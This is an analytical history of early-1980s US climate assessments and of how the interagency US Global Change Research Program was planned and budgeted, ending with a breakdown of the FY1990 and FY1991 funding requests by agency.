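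The chapters of the National Research Council volume mostly made the danger seem more distant. The one on emissions, by William Nordhaus and Gary Yohe, did so by changing the forecasting method. Earlier studies had usually extended a single growth rate for fuel use, such as 4.3% a year. Nordhaus proposed giving each uncertain quantity (population, economic growth, how easily other fuels could replace carbon and so on) a low, a middle and a high value. Ten such quantities would allow 59,049 combinations, and running the model on many combinations gives a range of outcomes, some more likely than others. Nordhaus and Yohe argued that a best guess alone was too narrow a basis for policy, and that a list of possible futures without likelihoods led to "endless arguments" about which to take seriously.

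On average, their runs had carbon dioxide reaching 600 parts per million, a nominal doubling, around 2070. The older method had given about 2035.

Other chapters supported the same conclusion. Revelle expected the sea to rise about 70 centimetres over a hundred years. Experts at a workshop he chaired thought it highly unlikely that the West Antarctic ice sheet could disappear in under 200 years, and estimated that its collapse could take about a thousand. The agriculture chapter predicted no harm to American farming for a generation, apart from less water for irrigation. A panel under Gunter Weller concluded that the temperature record did not yet confirm any effect of carbon dioxide.

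The committee asked for a vigorous and expanded research effort. It recommended no near-term change in energy policy, and William Nierenberg described its attitude as "concern, but not panic."

Two days before the committee published its report, the Environmental Protection Agency issued one with a far more alarming tone, *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?*

| | Environmental Protection Agency | *Changing Climate* |
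|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide doubles | By 2060 | About 2070 |
| Sea-level rise over about a century | 48 to 380 cm | About 70 cm |
| Changing energy policy now | No realistic option would help much | Not recommended |
| Main request | Research, especially on adapting | Research, including alternative fuels |

The dates for doubling are only ten years apart, but the agency assumed a somewhat higher climate sensitivity and forecast more than 5°C of warming by 2100. The only measure it found effective was a worldwide end to coal and shale oil starting in 2000. Even that would have reduced the warming only to 3.5°C, and the agency judged it economically and politically infeasible.

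The Reagan administration disliked the agency's report and argued, using *Changing Climate*, that it was overblown. Smagorinsky publicly agreed, saying the agency had been "hell-bent on coming up with spectacular numbers". Neither report led to a large program.

### Did the summary soften the science?

In 2008 the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell published a much harsher reading of *Changing Climate*. They argued that by 1980 scientists were converging on the view that governments should act to limit carbon dioxide, and that William Nierenberg wrote a summary that played down the physical scientists' concern. They argued that he favoured the committee's two economists, Schelling and Nordhaus, because he thought people would adapt easily. Nicolas Nierenberg, Victoria Tschinkel and a third author reply that the summary was the shared view of the whole committee and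 matched both the chapters and the science of the time. Nicolas Nierenberg and Victoria Tschinkel are William Nierenberg's children, which gives readers reason to check the argument with some care, but the reply quotes the report at length.

The panels agreed that warming was coming, but there is little evidence of a consensus in 1980 on what to do about it. MacDonald and the ecologist George Woodwell had both written to officials to object to synthetic fuels. But writing with his JASON colleagues, MacDonald concluded that the uncertainties were too great to justify "far-reaching actions" to limit the effects, and the Charney panel made no policy recommendation.

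The long summary, a synthesis of about ninety pages, reflects Revelle's chapter on sea level well. Revelle gave the figure of 70 centimetres and warned that a much faster rise was "not unlikely" in later centuries because of Antarctica. The summary repeats the figure, says the rise would continue, has a full page on the Antarctic ice and points out that 70 centimetres sounds modest only "on a calm day at the seashore".

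The critics have the better case on climate sensitivity. The executive summary kept the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C but added that, judging by the climate record, the lower part was more probable. Oreskes and her co-authors claimed that the chairman had inserted this without evidence. In fact it came from Weller's panel, which reasoned roughly as follows. The air held about 340 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the early 1980s. If the preindustrial level was 300, the extra heating so far was about 18% of what a doubling would bring. If it was 265, as another chapter suggested was possible, the share was about 36%. The measured warming was the same in both cases, so the lower starting level implies a climate about half as sensitive.

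Weller's panel said this inference held only if nothing else had been pushing temperatures up or down. By Nierenberg and colleagues' own account, the summary repeats the panel's conclusion without that condition, which makes it more reassuring than its source. The condition matters because a cooling influence, such as reflective air pollution, would hide some of the warming and make the climate look less sensitive than it was.

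The defenders also point out that thirteen of the twenty-one paragraphs in the executive summary are purely scientific. This is weak evidence, since a reader's sense of how serious a problem is can depend on the other eight. Their evidence about the committee is better. According to the preface, the members "wholeheartedly and responsibly" endorsed the general conclusions, with no major dissents. The committee's secretary, John Perry, recalled in 2007 that Jesse Ausubel, a staff member, had written the synthesis, with some guidance and editing from William Nierenberg. Most of the outside reviewers thought it balanced. One of the two who objected wanted it to be less alarming. The other, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, complained that the report as a whole gave an impression of "let's cool it", and wanted a prominent paragraph in favour of nuclear power.

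The summary was also blunter about the danger than its reputation suggests. The members wrote that they were "deeply concerned" and that "we may get into trouble in ways that we have barely imagined."

Nierenberg and colleagues have a much stronger case than the critics on the main charge, that the chairman overrode his scientists. The critics are right that the wording leaned towards reassurance in at least one important place. Most people saw the short version, since the *New York Times* printed the executive summary almost word for word.

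Even if Oreskes and her co-authors are right and a franker summary would have alarmed its readers, it might not have brought more money. The Environmental Protection Agency gave the same readers an alarming report in the same week, and they dismissed it.

### Villach

By 1985 the discussion had become international. A few years earlier, a meeting in Villach, Austria, had reached the usual conclusion that it was premature to plan how to control carbon dioxide and that scientists should do more research. In October 1985 scientists from 29 countries met there at a conference organised by two United Nations bodies and the International Council of Scientific Unions.

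The participants' main new point was to count other greenhouse gases, such as methane and the chlorofluorocarbons used in spray cans and refrigerators, together with carbon dioxide. They concluded that the combined heating could equal that of doubled carbon dioxide as early as the 2030s. This removed most of the delay that Nordhaus and Yohe had found for carbon dioxide alone. The participants kept Charney's range but told governments that the science was good enough to start working on policy and, if necessary, to consider a treaty.

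The conference participants attended as individual experts, and no government had to respond to their conclusions. The conference led to a small international advisory group and helped prepare the way for the IPCC. It was not tied to a US budget request, and US global change research did not become a presidential initiative until more than three years later.

### What the reports themselves lacked

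The American Institute of Physics history gives two main reasons why so little happened. The first is that politicians did not plan far ahead. When a scientist briefed an official on a 1979 report and told him that problems might develop in fifty years, the official replied, "Get back to me in forty-nine." The second is that climate scientists had no lobby. They were oceanographers, modellers and glacier specialists, some of whom had never heard of one another, and the scientists in each field looked after their own institutions.

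Both reasons are convincing but incomplete. The expected damage was still decades away when the money came in 1989, so the delay before any harm cannot be the whole explanation. A lobby also needs something to lobby for, and the reports seldom provided it.

The 1975 committee named a sum, but could not agree on the danger or get the agencies to divide the work. The panels of 1979 and 1982 agreed on the warming, but their reports covered climate sensitivity and included no budget. The Energy Department had the sum and wanted the job, but the Academy's own board turned against its plan. *Changing Climate* came closest to covering everything. It recommended research across the whole subject while Congress was waiting for the answer, but it also told Congress that there was time.

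Schelling's panel meant that last message as support for research, though it can easily be misread as opposition. If people can learn faster than the problem develops, research is a good buy. But a budget official trying to close a deficit could accept all of this and still put the spending off for a year, because the argument included no estimate of what would be lost by waiting. The reports also had no table, agreed to by the agencies, showing which agency would do which part of the work and at what price.

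## Who planned the program, and from which reports?

The agencies had such a table by January 1989, when the White House published *Our Changing Planet*, by the interagency Committee on Earth Sciences (CES), alongside the President's FY1990 budget. The committee had spent much of the previous year working out the table. It took the program's scientific structure mainly from research plans, which set out what scientists should study, who should do the work and with what instruments. A research plan is easier to agree on than an assessment of what scientists know, because people who disagree about how much the Earth will warm can still agree on what to measure.

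### Plans for studying the whole Earth

In 1982 NASA sponsored a workshop on "global habitability" under Richard Goody, one of the atmospheric physicists on Charney's panel. The National Academies' *Introduction and Background*, a chapter in a review of the program's first ten years, names this workshop as the program's immediate precursor. The participants stressed that over long periods the oceans, the air and living things behave as a single system, so research on them would have to cross disciplines, cover the globe and continue for decades.

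In workshops for the Energy Department, Roger Revelle and his colleagues had already outlined a very similar agenda for research on the carbon cycle, ecosystems and the human side of the problem. Good ideas about what to study had therefore existed for some years without attracting a large budget.

The National Research Council (NRC) held its own workshop at Woods Hole from 25 to 29 July 1983, almost exactly four years after Charney's panel met in the same town. Its report, *Toward an international geosphere-biosphere program* (1983), came out that December. "Geosphere" here means the air, water and rock, and "biosphere" means living things. The participants wanted an ambitious worldwide study of the causes and consequences of global change. According to the magazine Physics Today, Herbert Friedman, who chaired the commission behind the workshop, wrote in his preface of "the mysteries of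 the origin and survival of life in the biosphere".

The scientific argument for planning the research jointly was more concrete and had nothing to do with administrative convenience. In a 1983 passage that the National Academies later reprinted, the NRC granted that if the Earth were constant and its parts unconnected, each field could work at its own pace and treat the others' findings as "fixed boundary conditions", meaning values taken as given from outside the problem. Charney's panel did this when it took a doubling of carbon dioxide as given and asked only how much warming would follow. But warming can change how much carbon the forests, soils and oceans hold, which changes the amount of carbon dioxide in the air and therefore the warming. An ecologist who assumes a fixed climate and a climate modeller who assumes fixed forests will both miss this loop, however good their work is.

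The next plan was *Global change in the geosphere-biosphere* (1986), a 91-page volume from the United States Committee for an International Geosphere-Biosphere Program, chaired by John Eddy. The committee wanted to understand the processes that regulate the Earth's environment for life, how that environment is changing and how people influence it. It judged that "the state of our science is ready now" and that the work was urgent. It expected most of the measurements to come from the ground and the oceans. The committee also promised that the new program would work with existing programs in each discipline "without attempting to subsume them or to dictate their goals," which gave agencies with programs to protect little reason to object.

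The International Council of Scientific Unions launched the international program in 1986. In 1988 the National Research Council (NRC) published another plan, on what the United States should contribute to it first. The NRC later credited this plan with providing a scientific framework for studying climate and other global changes together. The plan's research areas included one on volcanic eruptions and other solid-Earth processes, and one on changes in the Sun's output and the Earth's orbit. Within a year, the government's program included both.

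### The case for a new kind of satellite

NASA had meanwhile convened its own committee, the Earth System Sciences Committee, which began work in November 1983. It is usually called the Bretherton committee after its chairman, Francis Bretherton. NASA needed scientists' support because Congress was unlikely to pay for a very expensive set of satellites that scientists had not endorsed. Bretherton had at first declined to chair the committee because of his research and teaching.

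The committee's main report, *Earth System Science: A Program for Global Change*, appeared in 1986. The committee proposed a new discipline that would treat the Earth as one set of interacting parts. According to the National Academies, it wanted "a scientific understanding of the entire Earth system on a global scale". It also recommended an Earth Observing System (EOS) to make long, unbroken records from space and from the ground.

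Most of the satellites already in orbit belonged to NOAA, which had built them for weather forecasting. According to the National Academies, their measurements were generally not accurate and precise enough over long periods for global change research. If a sensor's readings drift upwards by two tenths of a degree over ten years, the drift hardly affects tomorrow's forecast, but it is about as large as a decade of global warming, and a scientist looking at the record could not tell the two apart. A climate record also has to stay consistent when one satellite replaces another. NASA's stated aim for EOS was 30-year records of land cover, ocean colour, ozone, sea level and many other quantities.

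NASA builds satellites, so it had an obvious interest in a plan that required them. The argument about drift holds regardless of who makes it, but it doesn't settle how much of a research budget should go to satellites. Eddy's committee had wanted most measurements made on the ground and at sea. Satellites can map vegetation across a continent, but they cannot measure the carbon in a soil sample or the heat stored deep in the ocean. A good program would therefore need both kinds of measurement, and the two would compete for money.

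The CES put off this choice. Its first strategy included money for NASA to study the instruments and data systems, but described EOS only as "under consideration as a new initiative sometime over the next several years." Congress approved the start of EOS in October 1990. The agencies and OMB had therefore agreed on the program's structure before anyone had committed to the satellite series, which became its most expensive part.

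The Bretherton committee had addressed its recommendations to NASA, NOAA and the National Science Foundation, and NOAA had asked to receive them. The three agencies were competing to lead the field, but they therefore had a shared scientific report to work from before they had a joint budget.

### Why "global change" and not just warming?

By the mid-1980s scientists were worried about the ozone layer and the loss of forests as well as warming, according to *The US government and global environmental change research*, a case history by D. Kennedy of Harvard's Kennedy School. New satellites and computers made it seem possible to study all of these together. Eddy's committee gave a further reason: scientists could judge the effects of human activity only against the changes that would have happened anyway. To know whether people caused a warming, for example, scientists need to know about volcanoes,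 the Sun and past climates.

Scientists had studied the threat of chlorofluorocarbons to the ozone layer since 1974 and expected gradual losses. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe and rapidly worsening loss of ozone each spring over its station at Halley Bay. The survey could detect the loss because researchers had measured Antarctic ozone since the 1950s. Some scientists attributed it to winds and others to particles from the Sun. In August and September 1987 NASA flew an aircraft from Punta Arenas in Chile into the affected air and found that chlorine and bromine were destroying the ozone.

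The National Academies concluded from this episode that careful study had not prevented a complete surprise, and that researchers found the cause quickly only because they had decades of related work behind them. Both conclusions are arguments for measuring widely, including things nobody yet considers dangerous. They are weaker arguments for any particular budget, since almost any measurement might one day prove useful.

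The wide scope was also convenient for the agencies. In *The Challenge of Coordinating "Big Science"*, a study of three large federal research programs, Lambright (2003) writes that the term "global change" let them include more than climate, although climate was "the primary driver". A program on warming alone would have offered less to a geologist at the Geological Survey than to a climate modeller at NOAA. The NRC's 1988 plan covered the solid Earth mainly where it affects conditions for life, for example through eruptions. The CES's list of global changes included earthquakes, which have little to do with climate but are a core interest of the Geological Survey.

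Goody's and Friedman's workshops had adopted the wide scope four or five years before anyone tried to write a joint budget, so the agencies did not invent it to share out money. It was a scientific idea that happened to be broad enough to include all of them, and they then seem to have widened it a little further.

### A bad first meeting

William Graham, Reagan's science adviser and director of OSTP, signed the CES charter on 6 March 1987. He asked the committee to review federal research on the Earth, find the gaps, write long-range plans and deal with problems that affected two or more agencies. The charter mentions the greenhouse effect only once, in a request to prepare the administration's reply to Congress about a proposed International Year of the Greenhouse Effect in 1991. The committee would expire at the end of 1990 unless Graham or a successor renewed it.

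Interagency committees had a poor reputation. Lambright opens an earlier article, *The rise and fall of interagency cooperation* (1997), with Harold Seidman's description of them as "the crabgrass in the garden of government". Graham had put this committee under a coordinating council that Lambright calls "moribund", and he chose Tony Calio, the head of NOAA, as chairman.

At the first meeting Calio made clear that NOAA would lead a government-wide program, and the other agencies protested. OMB's representative then told them to expect no additional money even if they agreed on a program. This removed the main reason to put up with Calio's leadership, and the meeting collapsed. Calio soon left the committee and the government. According to *This far and no further*, Graham had to choose between abandoning the committee and relaunching it.

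The committee may have been dormant for months. Its charter required at least two meetings a year, but the source list in *Usable information for policy* (Pielke, 1995) dates the minutes of the second meeting to 1988.

Three senior managers rescued the idea. They ran climate research at NOAA, geosciences at the National Science Foundation and Earth-monitoring satellites at NASA. Lambright reports that they liked one another, and that each wanted more money for his own program and thought he needed the President's support to get it. With their agency heads' approval, they wrote to OMB and asked it to consider their three budgets for the subject together. The letter surprised and pleased OMB, which had criticised agencies for years for failing to coordinate. The three then worked with Graham on a planning document for what they called the US Global Change Research Program.

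In the National Academies' account, the letter came first and the agencies formed the committee "later that year". Lambright's order seems more likely. Graham had signed the charter by early March, so the letter could have come first only if it was sent in the first nine weeks or so of 1987. It also seems unlikely that OMB would have bluntly refused new money just after welcoming such an offer. More importantly, both accounts say the proposal for a joint budget came from the agencies' own managers. Neither mentions a new scientific finding that prompted it.

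### A chairman nobody feared

Dallas Peck, the director of the Geological Survey, took over as chairman. Lambright says he got the job because he was "non-threatening" to NOAA, NASA and the National Science Foundation. The committee's FY1990 budget table supports this, since the Geological Survey's request was the smallest of the seven. Lambright also says that those three agencies held the real power because they spent the most money and gave the committee the most time. They spent the most only if their satellites and other related programs are counted. In the budget table, NASA and NOAA came fifth and sixth, behind the Environmental Protection Agency, Energy and Agriculture.

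A subcommittee under Robert Corell, who headed geosciences at the National Science Foundation, set much of the program's scientific direction. The foundation pays for university research in almost every field and runs no weather service or satellites. Corell saw the word "National" in its name as an opening for leadership across the government. The subcommittee's members refused to use the word "lead" for any agency.

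The full committee had thirteen members by the time it published its strategy, but only seven represented agencies that did the research. The others included representatives of OMB, OSTP and the State Department. Members did not need to agree about the greenhouse effect to approve a plan for studying it. The Transportation Department, which joined in August 1988, was represented by S. Fred Singer, a physicist who later became a prominent critic of mainstream climate science.

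OMB was the most useful member of the CES. Because it took part, the committee's plans already had the administration's support, whereas an ordinary scientific committee has to hope that a budget examiner will read its finished report. The CES also worked inside the confidential White House budget process, so its members could negotiate over actual budget figures before the President announced them.

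### Seven boxes for every project

The committee sorted the agencies' work into seven "science elements", which it developed with the Academy's Committee on Global Change, the group planning the US part of the international program. This made the research plans usable in a budget, because the elements came from a scientific description of the Earth and each could include projects from several agencies.

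A study of methane from a wetland, for example, would go under biogeochemical dynamics, which covers the movement of carbon, nitrogen and similar elements. A study of how the wetland's plants respond to warmer summers would go under ecological systems, and a study of the water flowing through it would go under the climate and hydrologic system. The definitions also settled awkward cases by specifying, for instance, that ozone studies always counted as biogeochemistry and hydrology never did. Such rules prevent agencies from counting the same money twice.

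| Science element | What the committee put in it | Agencies with money in the FY1990 request | Share of the proposed increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate and hydrologic system | Physics of the air, oceans, ice and fresh water | All seven | 38% |
| Biogeochemical dynamics | Movement of carbon and other elements, including greenhouse gases and ozone | All except the Geological Survey | 27% |
| Ecological systems and dynamics | How living communities respond to change and affect the climate | All except NOAA | 20% |
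| Earth system history | Past conditions recorded in ice, sediments and tree rings | National Science Foundation, Geological Survey | 7% |
| Solar influences | Changes in the Sun's brightness and their effects | National Science Foundation, Energy, NASA | 6% |
| Solid earth processes | Exchanges between the ground and the air, water and living things | National Science Foundation, NASA, Geological Survey | 3% |
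| Human interactions | Effects of changing conditions on human activities | Environmental Protection Agency, Energy, Geological Survey | None |

The committee also classified the same money as research, observations, data management or facilities. An OMB examiner could therefore add up the budget by agency, scientific subject or type of work and get the same total.

The first strategy did not openly rank the elements. The committee promised to set priorities and define each agency's role in a fuller plan later in 1989. *Our changing planet*, the FY1993 report it issued under its later name, the Committee on Earth and Environmental Sciences, describes the research agenda as "priority-driven". But the FY1990 request already implied an order. The table shows each element's share of the total proposed increase, and three elements account for 85% of it. Although the agencies had widened the subject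 well beyond warming, climate came first and was the only element in which every agency had a stake.

About two thirds of the work under "human interactions", the element closest to policy, consisted of policy studies, most of them at the Environmental Protection Agency. Its budget stayed level while those of the other six elements grew. This fits the criticism, which Pielke repeats in *Original Sin* from his history of the program, that scientists and science administrators designed it to predict how the Earth would behave, with "no explicit link to the needs of policy makers". The quoted words are slightly too strong, because the committee did state that its goal was a sound scientific basis for policy. But it expected policymakers to wait for predictions and then use them, and it did not start by asking which decisions they faced.

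### Why the agencies went along

Each agency gave up some freedom to shift money, and in return its research managers got a better chance of a budget increase and some protection for it. According to Lambright, the committee's members planned the research together and worked out what each agency could contribute, the NRC reviewed the plans, and the committee then bargained with OMB over the total budget. Once global change research became a presidential initiative, OMB also "fenced" the money, so an agency could not cut its global change work after the committee and OMB had agreed on it.

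Suppose NOAA's leaders had to find savings and wanted to cut carbon research to spare the weather service. A fence would force them to find the savings elsewhere. Without one, they could make the cut, and the manager of the carbon program would have no one to appeal to. The fence suited research managers such as the three who had written to OMB, because it protected their programs from their own superiors. It also suited OMB. An article published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, says that scientists saw the program as a route to more funding, while OMB wanted better oversight of growing budgets spread over many agencies.

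The committee could also keep weak proposals out. Lambright says that it initially rejected the Department of Energy's participation because it considered the department's research plan "shoddy". The Academy's Climate Research Board had judged the department's 1977 bid in much the same way. The committee's rejection cannot have lasted long, because its first published budget included Energy, with the third-largest request, and it credited the department's carbon dioxide program with helping to lay the foundation for the whole effort. Still, the committee's ability to refuse an agency gave OMB some reason to trust that the total was not simply everything the agencies wanted.

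Department heads had the most to lose, and the committee's members had to keep their own superiors content, which they did not always manage. The Secretary of the Interior took offence when he found that he could not move money freely because of a committee whose chairman, Peck, worked for him. Someone on the committee also leaked to Congress a document that contradicted the administration's position on a global change issue. Allan Bromley, President George H. W. Bush's science adviser, then replaced the chairman with an administration loyalist who was also Corell's superior at the National Science Foundation.

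## What reasons did the first budget requests give, and how much money was new?

In January 1989 the Committee on Earth Sciences set out a request for $190.5 million for FY1990, 42% more than the $133.9 million that seven agencies were spending on global change research in FY1989. A year later it put FY1990 spending at $659.3 million and set out a request for $1,034.1 million for FY1991. The totals thus rose almost eightfold in two budgets. Most of the rise to $659.3 million came from a change in what the committee counted, while most of the further rise to $1,034.1 million was a request for new money. Both times, the committee argued mainly that scientists did not yet know enough for the government to choose sensible policies.

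### The case for $190.5 million

In his covering letter to Congress, William Graham named desertification, drought, volcanic activity and global warming as changes that could have a "tremendous" economic and social impact. He said the relative roles of people and nature in causing them were "scientifically undefined".

Citing that gap, the committee warned that responding to global changes without a strong scientific basis could be "futile and costly". It said reliable predictions would help the government make better decisions and help farmers, energy producers and regulators, who need to know how far and how fast conditions will change. The committee thought this was feasible in the 1990s because the science had matured, satellites and supercomputers would soon be ready, and international research programs already existed. These are reasons to expect the research to succeed, but they don't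 show how dangerous global change is.

The only loss for which the committee gave even a rough figure was the damage from the 1982–83 El Niño, which it put at billions of dollars worldwide. An El Niño is a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years and disturbs rainfall in many countries. The example was shrewd because the losses had already happened, another El Niño was sure to come, and a good forecast would be worth money whether or not carbon dioxide was warming the planet, so even a member of Congress who doubted the greenhouse effect had reason enough to vote for the program.

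The committee was guarded about warming itself. It reported that carbon dioxide had risen 25% in two centuries and attributed "part of this increase" to energy use and deforestation. It noted that the Earth had also warmed before industry existed, and called the potential for future warming and the human share of it "still poorly known". It gave no temperature forecast and no figure for climate sensitivity, although Academy reports had already given the same range for sensitivity three times.

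The phrase "part of this increase" was too cautious, judging by the committee's own later figures. In a January 1990 report, the Committee on Earth Sciences estimated that burning fuel and making cement had released about 200 billion metric tons of carbon over the past century, and that 130 billion tons of the carbon people had released from all sources remained in the air. People had therefore emitted more than enough to account for the whole rise. "Still poorly known" is easier to defend, because the top of the accepted range for climate sensitivity was three times the bottom, and scientists disagreed about whether they had detected any warming. But that phrase obscured the fact that every Academy panel to study the question since 1979 had expected the Earth to warm.

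The committee opened its 1989 report with the Antarctic ozone hole and the drought of 1988, which it said had led to calls for "fundamental change" in economic and social policies. It did not claim that greenhouse gases had caused the drought. It used the two events to show that politicians were under pressure to act and might commit the country to expensive measures before anyone could tell them what those measures would achieve.

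The committee expected some of the most significant effects on people to be regional, but it admitted that "current climate models cannot forecast at regional scales". Charney's panel had found the same weakness ten years earlier, in 1979, and treated it as a limit on what it could conclude. The budget request presented it as a problem that more money might fix.

### The studies that the documents name

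The three documents below are the two requests and the review that the NRC carried out in 1990.

| Document | Studies and plans it names | What they are there for |
|---|---|---|
| First request, January 1989 | The 1986 plans by John Eddy's and Francis Bretherton's committees, an international plan of action, and the National Climate Program's five-year plan | Recent examples of studying the Earth as one system, and planning that the agencies had to fit in with |
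| Second request, January 1990 | The committee's own strategy and research plan of 1989, the concepts of two international research programs, assessments of the ozone layer, and the IPCC's coming assessment | The basis for the new budget, and examples of what the program would supply |
| NRC review, 1990 | NASA's 1982 workshop, the NRC's 1983 workshop, and further plans from 1986 to 1990 | The origins of the program, and a standard for judging it |

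These are nearly all research plans. Neither request appears to mention the Charney report or the Academy's 1982 and 1983 assessments.

This is fairly good evidence of which documents the planners worked from, but much weaker evidence of influence. A budget booklet has no footnotes, and officials can absorb an idea from a report without citing it. The booklet plainly includes some of the assessments' findings, such as the rise in carbon dioxide, the importance of clouds and the ocean's role in delaying warming.

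Still, officials writing a budget request choose arguments they expect to persuade the people who must approve it. The committee could have quoted the country's most prestigious scientific body on the likely size of the warming, but it didn't. The text fits two explanations. The White House may not have wanted a spending document that also strengthened the case for controlling emissions. Or the assessments may have been less useful, because a planner with seven agencies to satisfy needs a list of things to measure.

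### The July plan and its rankings

In July 1989 the committee published the fuller plan it had promised, a 197-page document that ranked the research questions within each science element. J. Michael Hall, who directed climate and atmospheric research at NOAA, told The Scientist that the planners had tried to work out "what we need to know about the earth system and what is most problematic" (*Federal Agencies Rank Priorities For Global Climate*).

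In the climate element, research on clouds came first because, the committee later explained, there was "little disagreement" that existing climate models could not simulate clouds and rising air accurately. Ocean circulation and the movement of heat came next, followed by the exchange of water and energy between the land, air and sea. In biogeochemistry, the first priority was the flow of trace gases between living things, the air and the ocean. Clouds and the deeper ocean were two of the main weaknesses that Charney's panel had found in 1979, so the list matched its findings quite closely.

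The committee also drew up criteria for judging projects for the FY1991 budget. A project had to contribute to the program's goal, be ready to start, have links to other agencies or countries and have its own agency's approval. It also had to be the product of a "documented scientific planning and review process", which gave research plans a formal role in deciding who got money. Scientists could meet this requirement by planning a set of measurements and having the plan reviewed, but not by producing an estimate, however authoritative, of how much the Earth would warm. The best current programs had to receive adequate support before any new project did.

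The Academy, the American Geophysical Union (a society of earth scientists) and others reviewed the plan, and the committee said they strongly endorsed its approach.

Newspapers presented the program as a way to settle an argument. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Begin Study of Future of Planet Earth* reported that scientists disputed the "so-called greenhouse effect", that both sides lacked evidence, and that the researchers hoped to tackle the question early. The article exaggerated the dispute about whether warming would come, but it fairly summarized the government's stated reason for the research.

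### Uncertainty as the "salient feature"

The second request went to Congress in January 1990 with a letter from Allan Bromley. In the request, the Committee on Earth Sciences mentioned the 1988 drought, the suffering in the Sahel, the ozone hole and the debate about the greenhouse effect. It wrote that in virtually all these issues "the salient feature is the significant scientific uncertainty" about how the ocean, air and land will behave together.

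The committee then wrote that the "formidable costs associated with addressing environmental change" required the government to base its decisions on adequate knowledge. These are the costs of responding to environmental change, for instance by burning less coal. The committee did not estimate what warming itself would cost, and at that time it had almost nothing to draw on.

The argument was that research could prevent an expensive mistake. If a policy would cost $100 billion and might prove unnecessary, a research program costing $1 billion a year is a bargain, provided it yields an answer before the government has to decide. Thomas Schelling's panel had relied on the same condition in 1980 when it predicted that people would learn faster than the problem developed. The ocean delay described in the Charney report was a reason to doubt this prediction. The committee did not address this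 objection, though it promised to support "prudent near-term actions where justified".

Arguing that the science is uncertain can help people seeking research money, because people who disagree about policy can all support more research. Those who wanted emission controls could expect the research to prove them necessary, and those who opposed controls could expect it to prove them unnecessary, or at least to take a long time. But the same argument was available in 1979 as well as in 1990, so it cannot by itself explain why the government started paying.

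The committee was also more definite about causes than it had been a year earlier. It wrote that carbon dioxide was rising by about 0.4% a year "because of human activities", and that greenhouse gases were altering the balance between the energy the planet receives and the energy it gives off. But it stressed that the effect on climate was uncertain. The questions it said the program would help to answer included whether anyone had detected a global warming signal, so the program's founders were asking for money partly to find out whether warming had begun.

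The committee expected forecasts for the next 30 to 60 days to be available within three to five years. It expected to issue quarterly outlooks within about ten years, each with a forecast for the next three to six months and less detailed ones for one and two years ahead. It hoped that predictions of some climate processes 10 to 20 years ahead would emerge during the 1990s. Like the El Niño forecasts in the first request, the early forecasts would have been useful to farmers and water managers even if the greenhouse effect had turned out to be small.

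The second request also listed assessment reports among the benefits of funding research. The committee promised Congress periodic assessments of the "state of the science", produced through bodies such as the Academy's committees and the IPCC, and cited the ozone layer as a subject where this had already worked. The official case was therefore that research money would lead to good assessments, the reverse of the common account, in which assessments bring in the money.

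The Committee on Earth Sciences focused further on informing immediate decisions in its full research plan for FY1991, published later in 1990. It said its key emphasis was supplying the scientific information needed for current policy on ozone and greenhouse warming, and it treated a broad ability to predict changes in the planet as a longer-term goal.

### How a gap in knowledge became a list of projects

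The second request uses carbon as a worked example of how the committee got from uncertainty to budget lines. The example starts with a policy need. To judge any control on emissions, officials have to know how much of the carbon people release will stay in the air.

The committee then reported that fuel and cement had released about 200 billion metric tons of carbon in a century, and that clearing land might have released anywhere from almost nothing to 115 billion more. The 130 billion tons still in the air were therefore between 41% and 65% of the total, depending on how much clearing had released. The oceans, plants and soils must have absorbed the remaining 70 to 185 billion tons, but nobody knew how much each had absorbed.

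Forecasts depend on those percentages. If people release another 100 billion tons and the same share stays in the air, the atmosphere gains 65 billion tons in one case and 41 billion in the other. The difference comes entirely from ignorance about forests, soils and oceans, so a better climate model would not remove it. The natural sinks may also change. The committee noted a recent suggestion that northern vegetation and soils were absorbing more carbon, either because of new forests or because the extra carbon dioxide was helping plants grow. If plants stopped responding to the extra carbon dioxide, more of each year's emissions would stay in the air.

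From this the committee derived a list of things to measure, and the agencies divided them up:

- The National Science Foundation, NOAA and the Department of Energy would make precise measurements of carbon in seawater.
- NASA would observe ocean colour, which indicates how much plant life the surface water contains, and the winds that affect how fast gas passes between air and sea.
- Five agencies would study how forests, fields and other ecosystems gain and lose carbon.
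- Energy and the National Science Foundation would recover old air from ice cores.
- Energy would build better models of future emissions, while the National Science Foundation would compare countries' fuel use with their standard of living.

The Academy's earlier reports had lacked this division of labour. A budget examiner who asked why a ship should sample seawater in the Pacific could trace the reason to a decision about coal. The example shows that the case for the money was based on a specific list of unknowns, but not that $1,034.1 million was the right total or that each project belonged in the budget.

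### The jump to $659.3 million

The figures in the two requests, by agency, are as follows.

| Agency (millions of dollars) | FY1989 | FY1990 request | FY1990 as restated | FY1991 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 14.5 | 21.5 | 488.6 | 661.0 |
| National Science Foundation | 39.2 | 53.5 | 55.0 | 103.0 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 27.4 | 35.3 | 13.2 | 26.0 |
| Energy | 20.2 | 27.2 | 50.0 | 66.0 |
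| Agriculture | 18.3 | 22.7 | 21.2 | 47.4 |
| NOAA | 9.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 87.0 |
| Interior | 5.3 | 10.3 | 13.3 | 43.7 |
| **Total** | **133.9** | **190.5** | **659.3** | **1,034.1** |
| Total without NASA | 119.4 | 169.0 | 170.7 | 373.1 |

The restated FY1990 total was $468.8 million higher than the original request. NASA accounts for $467.1 million of the increase. The combined total for the other six agencies rose from $169.0 million to $170.7 million.

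In a footnote, the committee attributed the change to Congress's decisions on the FY1990 budget and to a "reevaluation" of which programs counted as focused and which as contributing. It added that most of the increase came from moving several NASA programs into the focused group. In January 1989 the Committee on Earth Sciences had listed programs it was leaving out because agencies had begun them for other purposes. These included NASA's research on the upper atmosphere and TOPEX/Poseidon, a satellite mission to measure the height of the sea surface. The committee expected to bring some of the listed programs in "over the next several years", and NASA's were included within a year.

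The Scientist's *1990 Budget Preserves Healthy Increase For Global Climate Change Research* reported a fivefold increase over 1989, to $664 million, and was blunter about the cause. It credited "a broader definition" more than "a bigger pocketbook", along with a cooperative Congress and "some sleight of hand". Two of its figures differ slightly from the committee's, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. Its total is about $5 million higher, and it gave the original request as $191.5 million, compared with $190.5 million in the committee's January table.

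"Sleight of hand" is a little unfair to the committee, which disclosed the change and had a reasonable case for it, since a satellite that measures the ocean surface is useful to climate research whatever NASA's original purpose was. But NASA's satellites and atmospheric research were in the federal budget under both counts, so the difference between $133.9 million and $659.3 million does not mean that the government quintupled its research on global change.

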